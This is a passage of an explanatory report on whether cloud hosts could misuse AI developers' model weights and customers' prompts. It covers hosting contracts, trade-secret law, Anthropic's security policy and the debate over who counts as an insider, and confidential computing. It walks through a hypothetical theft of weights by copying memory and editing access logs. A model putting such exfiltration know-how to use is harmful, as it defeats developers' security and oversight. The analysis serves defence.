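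The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed logs that Microsoft provided at the time only to customers who paid extra. The case involved email, not AI models, but a thief with the right credentials can also use a cloud host's own administrative tools against an AI developer who rents its machines, and the developer may depend on the host's logs to find out.

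### What the lack of a known case shows

The closest public evidence that a major host has misused its access is ambiguous. Amazon failed several of the tests Gao and colleagues ran in 2024, but compression or a software mistake could explain the failures. Microsoft reportedly had access to GPT-4's weights, but its agreement with OpenAI allowed this.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. If *P* is the probability someone would have given to misuse before looking at the record, and *d* is the chance that any misuse would have come to light by now, then the probability after finding no case is

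*P*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *Pd*)

Suppose someone starts with a 10% estimate that a host has misused its access. If they think there is an 80% chance that the public would have heard about such misuse, the lack of a known case lowers their estimate to about 2%. If they put that chance at only 5%, their estimate drops only to about 9.5%.

If a major host secretly replaced a popular open model for all its customers, the chance of detection is probably fairly high, because anyone with a copy of the weights can compare the replies. The chance is lower for a closed model, which few people outside the developer can check, and lower still if the host alters replies for only one customer. If a host copied a model's weights, the chance of detection may be very low, because copying leaves no trace in the replies and the host controls most of the records that would show it.

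An employee could still expose a theft, and this becomes more likely as more people are involved. But the known cases suggest that hosts are poor at detecting misuse themselves. All three hosts in the Dragos study learned of their breaches from outsiders, as Microsoft did in 2023. Dragos succeeded because its bait was useful to thieves. A developer could train its model to give a secret answer to a secret question, but this would identify a stolen copy only if the thief let outsiders use it, so it would not catch a host that kept the copy in its own laboratory.

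Some of the hosting relationships with the strongest conflicts of interest are also very new. SpaceX began hosting Anthropic in 2026, so even a record with no misuse would cover only a few months.

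## What do contracts and law forbid a host to do?

The big cloud hosts' standard contracts forbid them to use customers' content for their own purposes, except to run the service, check for abuse and obey the law. Criminal and civil law also punish anyone who steals a model, including a host's employee. Large developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI negotiate their own agreements with hosts and publish little of them, so the public terms mostly show what hosts promise to users.

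### Who may read prompts

Amazon's rules for its model service, Bedrock, are in the service terms of its cloud division, AWS, and in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Google's rules for most of its Gemini models are in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, which also covers other developers' models. Microsoft has a similar page for the models it sells directly, including OpenAI's.

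| Question | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the host train models on prompts? | No. Bedrock is not on the list of AI services whose content Amazon may use | Only with permission | Only with permission |
| When may its staff read prompts? | When software flags a request to certain Claude models or detects apparent child abuse images | When software flags a prompt. For Google's own models, customers with a master agreement are exempt by default | When software flags a prompt or a pattern of use, unless Microsoft has exempted the customer |
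| Does the model's developer receive prompts? | No | Yes, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not for OpenAI's models |

Microsoft describes its reviewers' access in the most detail. The reviewers are Microsoft employees who look up individual requests from secured computers, and a team manager has to approve each period of access. These rules restrain a curious employee, but only if Microsoft enforces them.

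Prompts to the most capable models get less privacy because some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires hosts to keep prompts and replies for at least 30 days when customers use its Fable or Mythos models, with temporary exceptions for some businesses. Amazon keeps the text and may have its own staff review flagged requests, while Google requires customers of Fable 5 to let it share the text with Anthropic. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* also requires customers to agree to 30-day storage outside their own accounts and to human review where necessary. The addendum also covers several OpenAI models, so switching hosts can change who reads a customer's prompts even if the model stays the same.

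Virtualization Review (2026) reported that Claude on Microsoft's service runs in Azure, while Anthropic is the data processor, the company that handles the data on the customer's instructions. Customers of the service therefore have to trust both companies.

### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention restricts only storage, so the host's machines still process the prompt in readable form. AWS's *Data retention* says that under the strictest setting, AWS writes nothing to durable storage and shares nothing with the developer. If a customer chooses this setting and then calls a model that requires retention, Bedrock rejects the request. The customer can test that rejection, but can't test whether Bedrock keeps copies of the requests it accepts. Microsoft shows customers who are exempt from logging for abuse checks a setting that confirms the logging is off, but this is also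 the host's own report. In the Dragos tests, some smaller companies ignored such settings.

At Google, customers have to turn off several features to get zero retention. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists them:

- Answers that draw on Google Search leave logs for up to three days, and answers that draw on Google Maps leave them for 30. Customers who use these features can't switch off the storage.
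- One of Google's interfaces stores conversations unless the customer tells it not to.
- Gemini models cache inputs and outputs for up to 24 hours. When memory fills up, some models move key-value caches to disk, encrypted with Google's own key. Customers can turn this off.

Google could turn the disk caches back into text, because it has both the Gemini weights and the encryption key. It promises to use the caches only to speed up the customer's own requests.

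These rules can also change quickly. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that monitors companies' terms, counted 13 material changes to AWS's service terms in 115 days. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* still ruled out any human review of prompts. On June 1, AWS added that it might store prompts and replies for up to 30 days, according to ConductAtlas. Later that month, AWS launched Claude Fable 5 on the condition that customers share their prompts and replies with Anthropic. Data sent to earlier models had stayed within AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS has since replaced the sharing with review by its own staff, and it says nothing changed for the older Claude models.

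Under its standard agreement, AWS can change the terms by posting a new version, and customers accept the new terms by continuing to use the service. A customer who last checked the terms in April would later have been wrong about who could read its prompts.

### What hosts promise about weights

A developer that rents virtual machines is an ordinary customer, and its model weights are part of its content. In its standard agreement, AWS (2026) promises not to access or use that content except to provide the service or comply with the law. In the August 2025 version of its service terms, AWS (2025) also promised not to compete with a customer by using the customer's content or usage data that AWS can link to the customer's account.

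That wording doesn't cover totals across customers. If AWS added up several AI developers' chip use and gave the total to the team behind its Nova models, it would arguably keep its promise. If the total covered only two or three large developers, the team could learn nearly as much from it as from the separate figures. Amazon's promise to the European Commission about marketplace sellers does cover totals.

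In a model service, the developer gives the host a copy of the model. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and runs. Developers can't enter those accounts, so they can't see customers' prompts or inspect how AWS handles the developers' models. The page describes no barrier between the weights and AWS. AWS's service terms forbid customers to extract a model's weights, but that clause doesn't bind AWS.

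Google's and Microsoft's pages for users cover prompts and models that customers have adapted, but not an outside developer's original weights. Any promise about those weights would be in the private agreement between the developer and the host. Anthropic reportedly had such agreements with Amazon and Google.

### Amazon's promise of no operator access

AWS's service terms state that its staff have "no technical means" to read, copy or change a customer's content on its Nitro servers. This promise is unusually strong, because most contracts state only what a host's staff are allowed to do. AWS would be in breach if an employee had such means, even if nobody had used them.

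The promise rests on the design of the servers. According to AWS, nobody can log in to the machine underneath a customer's virtual machine or read its memory. Maintenance staff have to use a small set of commands. Each command requires authorization and is logged, and none gives access to customers' data.

AWS hired the security company NCC Group to check the design in late 2022, and NCC Group published its report in 2023. The reviewers compared the design with specific claims AWS had made, including that employees can't log in to the underlying servers and that the system logs every use of the maintenance commands. They found no gaps in the design that would undermine these claims. AWS called the result "independent third-party validation" in a statement that Global Security Mag published as *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*.

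NCC Group reviewed only the system's architecture. Such a review can show that the design would keep employees out if AWS built and ran it as described, but not that every server in use matches the design or that AWS has changed nothing important since 2022. The claims reviewed covered logins, maintenance commands and software updates, but not someone opening a server and attaching recording equipment. The review took place before AWS released Bedrock to the public in September 2023, so it provides little evidence of how AWS handles weights inside that service.

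The promise is most useful against a lone technician or a few colluding administrators. It is weaker against AWS's executives, who could order a new version of the software with a backdoor. That would breach AWS's contract, but customers would see no difference.

### Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models

A contract can also give a host access to a model. Under terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. An April 2026 amendment made the license non-exclusive but kept that date.

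Under the 2025 announcement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods for developing models, were to end by 2030 at the latest. This earlier deadline did not apply to weights, architecture or the code for running and fine-tuning models, because they did not count as research. The announcement also allowed for the possibility that Microsoft would use OpenAI's technology to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most valuable work), subject to limits on computing power.

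Microsoft may be licensed to copy OpenAI's weights to study them, which would probably be theft if another host did it. Outsiders know the agreement mainly from the companies' summaries, which leave out most of the conditions, so they can't tell exactly where permitted use ends. OpenAI can enforce those limits in court, but it first has to learn how Microsoft is using the technology inside Microsoft's laboratories.

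### Which restraints a customer can check

Hosting contracts contain other restraints, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Term | What it does | What the customer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Information barrier | Stops hosting staff from passing customers' secrets to the host's own model team | Almost nothing from outside |
| Audit right | Lets the customer or its auditor inspect the host | Only what the contract opens to inspection |
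| Certification report | Gives an auditor's findings on the host's controls | The report, but not the controls |
| Breach notice | Requires the host to report a break-in or leak | Only the notices that arrive |
| Liability cap | Limits what the host has to pay | The exact limit |
| Suspension right | Lets the host cut off service | The conditions, and any cutoff |

The last two terms are the easiest to check, and they mainly protect the host.

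An audit right is weaker than it sounds, because large hosts usually meet it by handing over a certification report. Few would let thousands of customers send inspectors into shared buildings. EU law gives banks firmer rights to inspect the suppliers they depend on for critical work. An AI developer has only the rights it can negotiate, though one that spends billions of dollars a year has a lot of bargaining power.

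A certification report covers a past period and rests on samples. In one such report, the management of AWS (2024) stated that its controls had been effective from October 2023 to September 2024 and gave "reasonable assurance" that it had met its commitments. Auditors test such statements by, for example, picking some employees' access requests and checking that someone approved them. This works well for finding sloppy practice, such as accounts left open after people leave. It is less likely to reveal a few people who hide what they do, and it isn't designed to prove that nobody copied a particular model.

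A host can only report a breach it notices, and none of the three hosts in the Dragos study did. European law requires a company that processes personal data for others to report a breach of that data without undue delay. This rule can cover prompts, but weights are not normally personal data, so a developer needs a contract clause that requires the host to report a breach of them.

AWS's standard agreement excludes liability for lost profits and "the value of your content", and caps liability for other losses at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Suppose a law firm pays $40,000 a year to use a hosted model and loses a client worth $2 million a year because of a leak. Under these terms, the firm can't recover the lost income, and can recover at most $40,000 for everything else. The limits don't apply where the law forbids them. Courts in many US states won't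 let a company limit its liability for deliberate wrongdoing, but the firm would have to prove that the wrongdoing was deliberate.

AWS can suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably decides that the customer's use is a security risk or could expose AWS to liability. It can also end the standard agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, compared with 90 days in SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic. A customer that accuses AWS of misconduct therefore has to consider how quickly it could move to another host.

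### Trade-secret law

A technician at a host has usually signed no contract with the developer, but can still break the law by copying the developer's model. The law is unsettled on whether copyright protects weights, because a training process produced them rather than a human author. Trade-secret law fits better. In the United States, it protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Closed weights should meet this test even on a rented machine, if the developer has taken precautions such as confidentiality clauses, encryption and access limits.

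The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The owner must show that someone acquired the secret by improper means, such as theft or breaking a duty of secrecy, or used or disclosed it without permission. A court can order the defendant to stop using the secret, compensate the owner for its losses, and give up any gains from the secret. If the defendant acted willfully and maliciously, the court can award up to twice that amount in additional damages. In extraordinary cases, it can have officers seize the stolen material before the defendant knows about the lawsuit.

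The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing a trade secret a crime. An individual faces up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government. A company faces a fine of up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, including the development costs it avoided, whichever is greater. If a host avoided $1 billion in research and training costs by copying a model, the fine could reach $3 billion. A liability cap in the hosting contract would not reduce that fine.

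In the earlier calculation of whether misuse is worthwhile, these penalties raise *L*, the loss from exposure, but leave *p*, the chance of exposure, nearly unchanged. A large *L* will deter a company with a lot to lose, but it does less to deter a technician who expects nobody to look at the logs, or an intruder working from a country that won't extradite.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had begun copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centers to a personal account in 2022, and Google did not discover it until late 2023. Google's files were on its own network, where it controlled all the monitoring, whereas a developer whose weights are on a host's network controls much less of the monitoring.

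Trade-secret law protects a developer's business information less well than its model weights. Order volumes and launch dates can be trade secrets too, but the host receives them legitimately, so the developer would have to show that the host used them for a forbidden purpose, such as setting the price of its own model. Independent discovery is also legal, and a host with its own research team could claim to have discovered the secret that way.

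### Orders from courts and governments

Every confidentiality promise in these contracts has an exception for valid legal orders. AWS says it will tell the customer about an order unless the law forbids it, and US courts can impose such a ban.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute over whether a US warrant covered emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. It requires providers subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" even if the data is abroad. Investigators still need a warrant or another suitable order, and the provider can challenge it, for instance because it conflicts with another country's law. But they may still be able to obtain prompts from a data center in Paris if an American company runs it. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never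 go to US authorities without France's consent.

Private lawsuits can also override promises to delete data. In May 2025, the court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation to keep new chats lasted until September. The order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI did not store their prompts and an order to preserve records does not by itself oblige a company to start creating them.

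The CLOUD Act neither requires hosts to be able to decrypt data nor forbids it, so a host that can't read something may have little to hand over. If Nitro works as AWS describes, AWS would have to build a new tool before it could copy a customer's memory for investigators. It is uncertain whether a US court could force AWS to build one. In 2016, the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock a suspect's iPhone, but the FBI found another way in and dropped the case before the judge ruled. British law goes further and lets the government order some companies to keep the ability to hand over readable data.

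The government could also order a host to hand over a model's weights, for example as evidence or for an intelligence investigation. A developer could not treat this as theft, because the US trade-secret statutes exempt lawful government activity.

### If an employee copied the weights

Suppose an engineer at a host uses a diagnostic tool to copy the memory of the machines that run a closed model. Over several weeks, the engineer assembles the weights and takes them home on a drive.

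The developer would probably not notice, because its own monitoring would show normal traffic. The host could find out if the tool kept a log and someone asked why an engineer had used it so often. If their contract requires it, the host would then have to tell the developer, and could lose a large customer by admitting the failure. Otherwise, the theft might be discovered only when the engineer tried to sell the model, or when a buyer released a product whose replies resembled the original's.

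If executives had ordered the copying, the people who review the logs would work for them, so the developer's best chance of learning about it might be a report from an employee. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an employee would not be liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime.

To win a lawsuit against the engineer, the developer would have to prove that the weights were secret, that it had taken reasonable care to protect them, and that the engineer took them without permission. The drive and the logs should make this fairly easy. A criminal conviction would also require proof beyond reasonable doubt that the engineer meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew that taking the weights would harm the owner.

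The case against the host is harder, because an engineer who stole the model for personal profit was probably not acting for the host. The developer might have to argue that the host broke its security promises. But AWS, for example, promises only "reasonable and appropriate measures" in its standard agreement, and an employee could steal the model even if the host had taken such measures. To show that the host itself wanted the model, the developer would need internal messages, or evidence that the host's own team had used the copy.

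The host would hold most of this evidence. A court can order the host to produce it, but usually only after the developer has presented enough facts to make its claim plausible. A developer with only a suspicion may never get such an order. The developer also has to sue within three years of when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it.

The weights could stay secret if officers seized the drive before the engineer shared them, though investigators could not rule out another copy. If a rival company had the weights, its engineers would remember what they had learned even after a court made them delete the files. If the engineer had posted the weights online, secrecy would be lost permanently. The developer could still claim damages, but the engineer could not pay for a model worth billions, and the host would invoke the liability cap in its contract.

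## Do developers' security commitments cover their hosts?

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will protect their models' weights and from whom. Anthropic says its protections should withstand corporate spies, but it has never clearly said whether that includes spies who work for the companies that run its models. In November 2025, a critic argued that the promise does cover those spies and that Anthropic was probably not keeping it.

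### RAND's five security levels

Developers often describe the protection of weights using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND. Each level is defined by the strongest attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
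| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

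The scale mostly measures how much effort an attacker can put into breaking in, but a host already has access. A technician who steals alone resembles the insiders SL3 is meant to stop. If a large host's executives wanted a customer's weights, they could easily pay for the 100 specialists SL4 is meant to stop, and those specialists would not have to break in.

RAND advised developers to keep copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, and use confidential computing while the model runs. For SL5 it added completely isolated networks, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and special hardware that processes prompts without releasing the weights. RAND expected developers to need government help to reach SL5.

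These measures are much harder to rely on in another company's building. A developer that sells its model in dozens of cloud regions can't keep the weights in only a few places. A host could also bypass a device that limits outgoing data, just as it can a cap set in software. The developer would need its own guards or inspectors on site, or hardware that protects the weights even from the host that owns the hardware.

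### Anthropic's promise and the May 2025 change

Anthropic's main framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which groups protections into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) includes criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and states that use untargeted methods among these attackers. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten other groups with similar resources.

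Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on May 14, 2025, and changed one footnote. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its security promise. It now excluded all "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision. Eight days after the change took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

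Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reprints the changelog in which the company gave its reasons. ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thought they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that because few employees could steal the weights, they made little difference to the overall risk. This reasoning concerns danger to the public, not the loss of a trade secret to a competitor, and it mentions employees but not hosts.

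In its May 2025 report on putting ASL-3 protections into practice, Anthropic listed attacks on cloud providers among the ways a thief might reach the weights. It also required outside companies that run its models to have controls equivalent to its own, including protections against insiders, audit logs, and code reviews by more than one person. These controls can stop a technician or an intruder, but a host's executives can order changes to them.

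### Habryka's argument

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued that Anthropic's promise to stop corporate espionage teams covered teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He published the post on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude.

Claude was available in so many of the three companies' cloud regions that its weights were almost certainly in many ordinary data centers, not only in the high-security ones built for governments. An executive who wanted a copy could send a team to one of these sites. Colleagues could edit the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine. Habryka thought Anthropic probably had neither its own cameras there nor logs that the host could not alter. He thought a competent team with unlimited access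 to a machine could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka also considered whether the hosts were among the ten or so powerful groups that Anthropic excluded. He thought not, because their teams would not need new hacking techniques, and because a list that included every company with Amazon's or Google's skills would probably have more than ten names.

Habryka's evidence about the hosts' security was indirect. He had not seen Anthropic's arrangements with them, and relied partly on the design guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which recommends many protections that data centers do not normally have. One commenter answered that Amazon's staff have no way to read customers' data on its Nitro servers, and cited NCC Group's review. But that review did not cover physical tampering, the kind of attack Habryka had in mind.

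Habryka complained that Anthropic had promised more than it was doing, which made the rest of its policy harder to trust. He did not consider its choice of hosts especially reckless.

### Who counts as an insider?

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that a host could not extract the weights even with the support of its senior executives. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that the May 2025 change dealt with that concern.

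Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said more directly that the policy did not cover the threat Habryka described. The two replies are compatible, because Anthropic could require the same controls at every host without promising that the controls would stop the host's own leadership.

But the May 2025 change excludes a host's executives only if they are "insiders". Habryka said that everyone he had asked took the word to mean people who work at Anthropic. Karnofsky cited guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA to support a broader meaning, and argued that people with authorized access pose similar problems whoever employs them. RAND's report is ambiguous. As a comment under the post pointed out, RAND gives company employees as an example of insider threats, so the term could include others, but almost everywhere it mentions only employees.

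The definition greatly affects how many people Anthropic promises to stop. Habryka had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and estimated that Karnofsky's reading would raise this to between 2,000 and 3,000. Karnofsky disagreed because he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights. Habryka replied that the policy referred to access to the systems that process the weights, and that many more people have that access.

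Karnofsky later said that he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorized to access the weights, and that he did not know why the policy used broader wording. On his reading, the attackers Anthropic promises to stop include a host's technician who can touch the machines but is not authorized to access the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against such people, though he did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners' security. Habryka thought that impression was probably wrong.

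Karnofsky's explanation is hard to reconcile with his first reply. If the exclusion covers only authorized people, it covers a host's executives only if Anthropic has authorized them. But The Information's sources had said that Google and Amazon had no access to Anthropic's weights under their agreements, which suggests that few people there were authorized.

### How likely is a theft by a host?

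Habryka guessed there was a 50% chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a corporate espionage team capable of such a theft. He gave about a 6% chance that one of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Both numbers are his own judgment and aren't based on data about how often companies steal from their customers.

Karnofsky doubted that the companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, objected on X that the theft would be a felony, that executives would not treat it as a business calculation, and that there was about zero chance that Microsoft had a team to attack its own American customers. Habryka answered that executives under enough pressure sometimes commit felonies. His example was Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that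 it had installed software in its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests.

The Volkswagen case shows that a large company can commit a serious fraud despite the risk of prison, but not how often this happens. Volkswagen also began its fraud because its engines could not otherwise meet legal limits, while a host that wants a better model has legal ways to get one, such as hiring researchers or buying more chips.

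The year covered by Habryka's estimate ended in November 2026 without a known attempt. If an attempt had a 10% chance of becoming public by now, the absence of reports lowers the estimate only from 6% to about 5.4%.

Habryka also gave an example of how theft could become profitable. Suppose 30% of a company's value depends on having the best AI model, and stealing a rival's weights makes this 10 percentage points more likely. The expected gain is

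30% × 10% = 3% of the company's value.

If the chance of being caught is 10% and exposure would cost a share *L* of the company's value, the expected loss is 10% × *L*, so theft pays unless *L* is more than 30%. The result depends heavily on the chance of being caught:

| Chance of being caught | Loss at which theft stops paying |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% of the company's value |
| 10% | 30% |
| 3% | 100% |
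| 1% | More than the company is worth |

Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days after the fraud became public. A loss of that size would be just enough to deter a host with a 10% chance of being caught. At a 1% chance, the expected loss would be smaller than the gain even if exposure were certain to destroy the company.

Habryka agreed that theft did not look like a good bet in 2025. His numbers describe a situation that he said might arise within months, and several of them make theft look more worthwhile. Amazon and Microsoft earn most of their money from other products, so 30% may be too high. If only 5% of a company's value depended on having the best model, the gain would be 0.5%, and a loss of just over 5% would cancel it.

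The calculation also assumes that the theft succeeds and that the stolen weights stay useful. If the team had only a 50% chance of getting a working copy, the expected gain would halve, but a failed attempt could still be discovered. The theft must also stay secret for years. If the chance of being caught were 10% every year, it would be about 41% over five years (1 − 0.9⁵), and a loss of a little over 7% would then make theft unprofitable. If a host owned part of the developer, losses on its shares would offset some of its gain.

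A calculation for the whole company also leaves out how people inside it make decisions. The shareholders would get most of the gain, but the executives who gave the order could go to prison, and every engineer they involved could report them. A cautious board would refuse a small expected gain that carried a 10% chance of disaster, but a manager whose career depended on the company's next model might accept it without telling the board.

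### Anthropic's current policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, does not name any cloud host. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and the executive responsible for the policy reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. The detailed list of attackers is no longer in the policy but in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are published every three to six months. Anthropic can depart from the protections described in these reports as long as it tracks notable changes and reports them, usually in the next Risk Report.

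In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic still aimed to protect the weights from corporate espionage and still excluded sophisticated insiders. It kept the broad wording about access to systems that process the weights and did not say whether a host's staff count as insiders. Habryka had suggested explicitly exempting major hosts, using a different word for the excluded group, or at least clearly defining "insider". The report does none of these, although it lists services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the places where Claude runs.

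Many of the ten security controls the report describes apply to Anthropic's staff and equipment. For example, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, and only approved devices can log in to the systems that hold them. A host's engineer who reads a machine's memory through the hypervisor would need neither that approval nor an approved device. Another control prevents anyone from saving weights outside approved storage, but it relies on the cloud's policy software, which the host runs. These measures could work very well against someone who steals an Anthropic employee's password but do little against the host.

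The August 2026 Risk Report kept the same exclusions, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic acknowledged that neither it nor any other leading developer could currently stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers. It also expected the problem to get harder as it added computing capacity from providers of varying security. The public version redacts caveats on six of the ten controls, so readers can't tell whether any of those caveats concern hosts.

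For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, but it does not commit to reaching that level alone. For models that can automate AI research, it adds that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, Anthropic could meet this recommendation without protecting its weights from them. This exception makes sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, since both companies already have powerful models, but it would not protect Anthropic's trade secrets from them.

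All these commitments concern the weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard includes no promise to users that a host can't read their prompts. Anthropic's separate roadmap for safety work includes preventing sabotage and manipulation of its models. This would apply to a host that secretly edited the weights, but Anthropic describes the roadmap's contents as goals, not firm commitments.

### OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon

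*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the frameworks of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all covered the security of model weights. It compares the versions in force in December 2025, some of which may have changed since.

| Developer | Framework | Protection for weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, Version 2 | Security controls during development for models with "High" capability or above |
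| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, Version 3.0 | RAND levels, from SL2 for help with weapons to SL4 for fully automated AI research |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Protection from most criminal groups and insiders for high-risk models, and stricter measures for critical ones |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Its own cloud's protections, including Nitro servers and AWS's key server |

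Outsiders have the clearest standard for judging Google's framework, because RAND published what each security level involves. But even SL4 does not specify whether a rival that owns the machines counts as an attacker. Microsoft mentions insiders, which raises the question of who counts as one, as Anthropic's policy does.

The question matters less for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which run their own models mostly in their own data centers. OpenAI is in much the same position as Anthropic because it rents machines from all three competitors. METR compares the frameworks on nine points, such as when developers test their models and when they would stop development, but has no separate category for hosting.

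Even a strong framework at a host may not protect the host's customers. Amazon's commitments apply when an "Amazon frontier model" becomes dangerous enough, so they don't cover Claude when it runs on Amazon's machines. Claude's protection there depends on Anthropic's policy and on the two companies' private agreement. METR's list of 12 companies with frameworks doesn't include Oracle, CoreWeave or Akamai, which host models but are not known to develop leading ones.

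## How does confidential computing keep a host out?

Confidential computing uses hardware to stop the owner of a machine from reading or changing what a customer runs on it, whereas contracts and security frameworks rely on the host's staff following rules. The processor encrypts the customer's data in memory with a key that the host's staff and software can't obtain. A developer can also withhold the key to its model's weights until the hardware has signed a statement of which code is running. The developer and its users still have to trust the company that made the hardware.

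The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, says the goal of confidential computing is to make an attack by a machine's owner too difficult or too expensive to be worthwhile. A host could still get in, but copying a model might take a laboratory, specialists and weeks of work instead of a few commands.

### The three parts of a TEE

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a machine. It can hold a single program, as with Intel's SGX, or a whole virtual machine, as with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Chrapek and colleagues tried both of Intel's versions and found TDX much easier to use with complex AI software. But with TDX, the user has to trust the virtual machine's entire operating system, and a flaw there could let an attacker in.

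The first part of a TEE is isolation. The processor blocks everything outside the TEE from reading the protected memory, even the hypervisor that assigned it. It also turns off debugging tools, such as breakpoints and performance counters, that could reveal what the program is doing. The hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine runs and can stop it at any time.

The second part is memory encryption. Each protected virtual machine has its own key, and a circuit on the processor encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on its way back. Someone who copies the memory gets unreadable values. Ordinary chips can't multiply encrypted numbers, so the processor decrypts, for example, a 3 and a 2, multiplies them, and encrypts the 6 before it leaves the chip.

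Attestation, the third part, lets someone check the other two remotely. The hardware signs a statement identifying the code it has started, using a private key that only it can use. The manufacturer's certificate confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Without attestation, a developer could not tell a real TEE from an ordinary virtual machine that the host had labeled as protected.

The statement identifies code by its hash, a short number calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the result with those before it:

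*R*new = *H*(*R*old ‖ *H*(component))

*R* is the value in a protected register, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value. If a host alters the second of five components, the register ends up with a different value, even if the other four are unchanged. To hide the change, the host would have to find a different component with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do with modern hash functions.

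A correct hash shows that the code is approved, but not that it is safe. If the approved program saves every prompt to a log, attestation will still succeed.

### How a server gets the key to the weights

The developer first encrypts the weights and can then leave the files in the host's ordinary storage. The key that decrypts them stays under the control of the key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a machine obtains it:

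1. The host starts a TEE containing the inference program. The program holds no secrets, because the host can read it before it starts.
2. The hardware measures the code, producing the hash described above.
3. The program creates a one-time pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which never leaves the TEE, can decrypt it.
4. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement and the public key.
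5. The key server checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the measurement is on its list of approved programs.
6. The key server encrypts the weights' key with the one-time public key and sends it back.
7. The program decrypts the key, and then the weights, inside the TEE.

The host carries all these messages but can't use what it sees. If it replaced the one-time public key with its own to get the weights' key, the key server would detect the change because the hardware's signature covers the public key. The host could also resend an old statement. To prevent this, a key server can send a random number at the start and require the hardware to include it in the signed statement.

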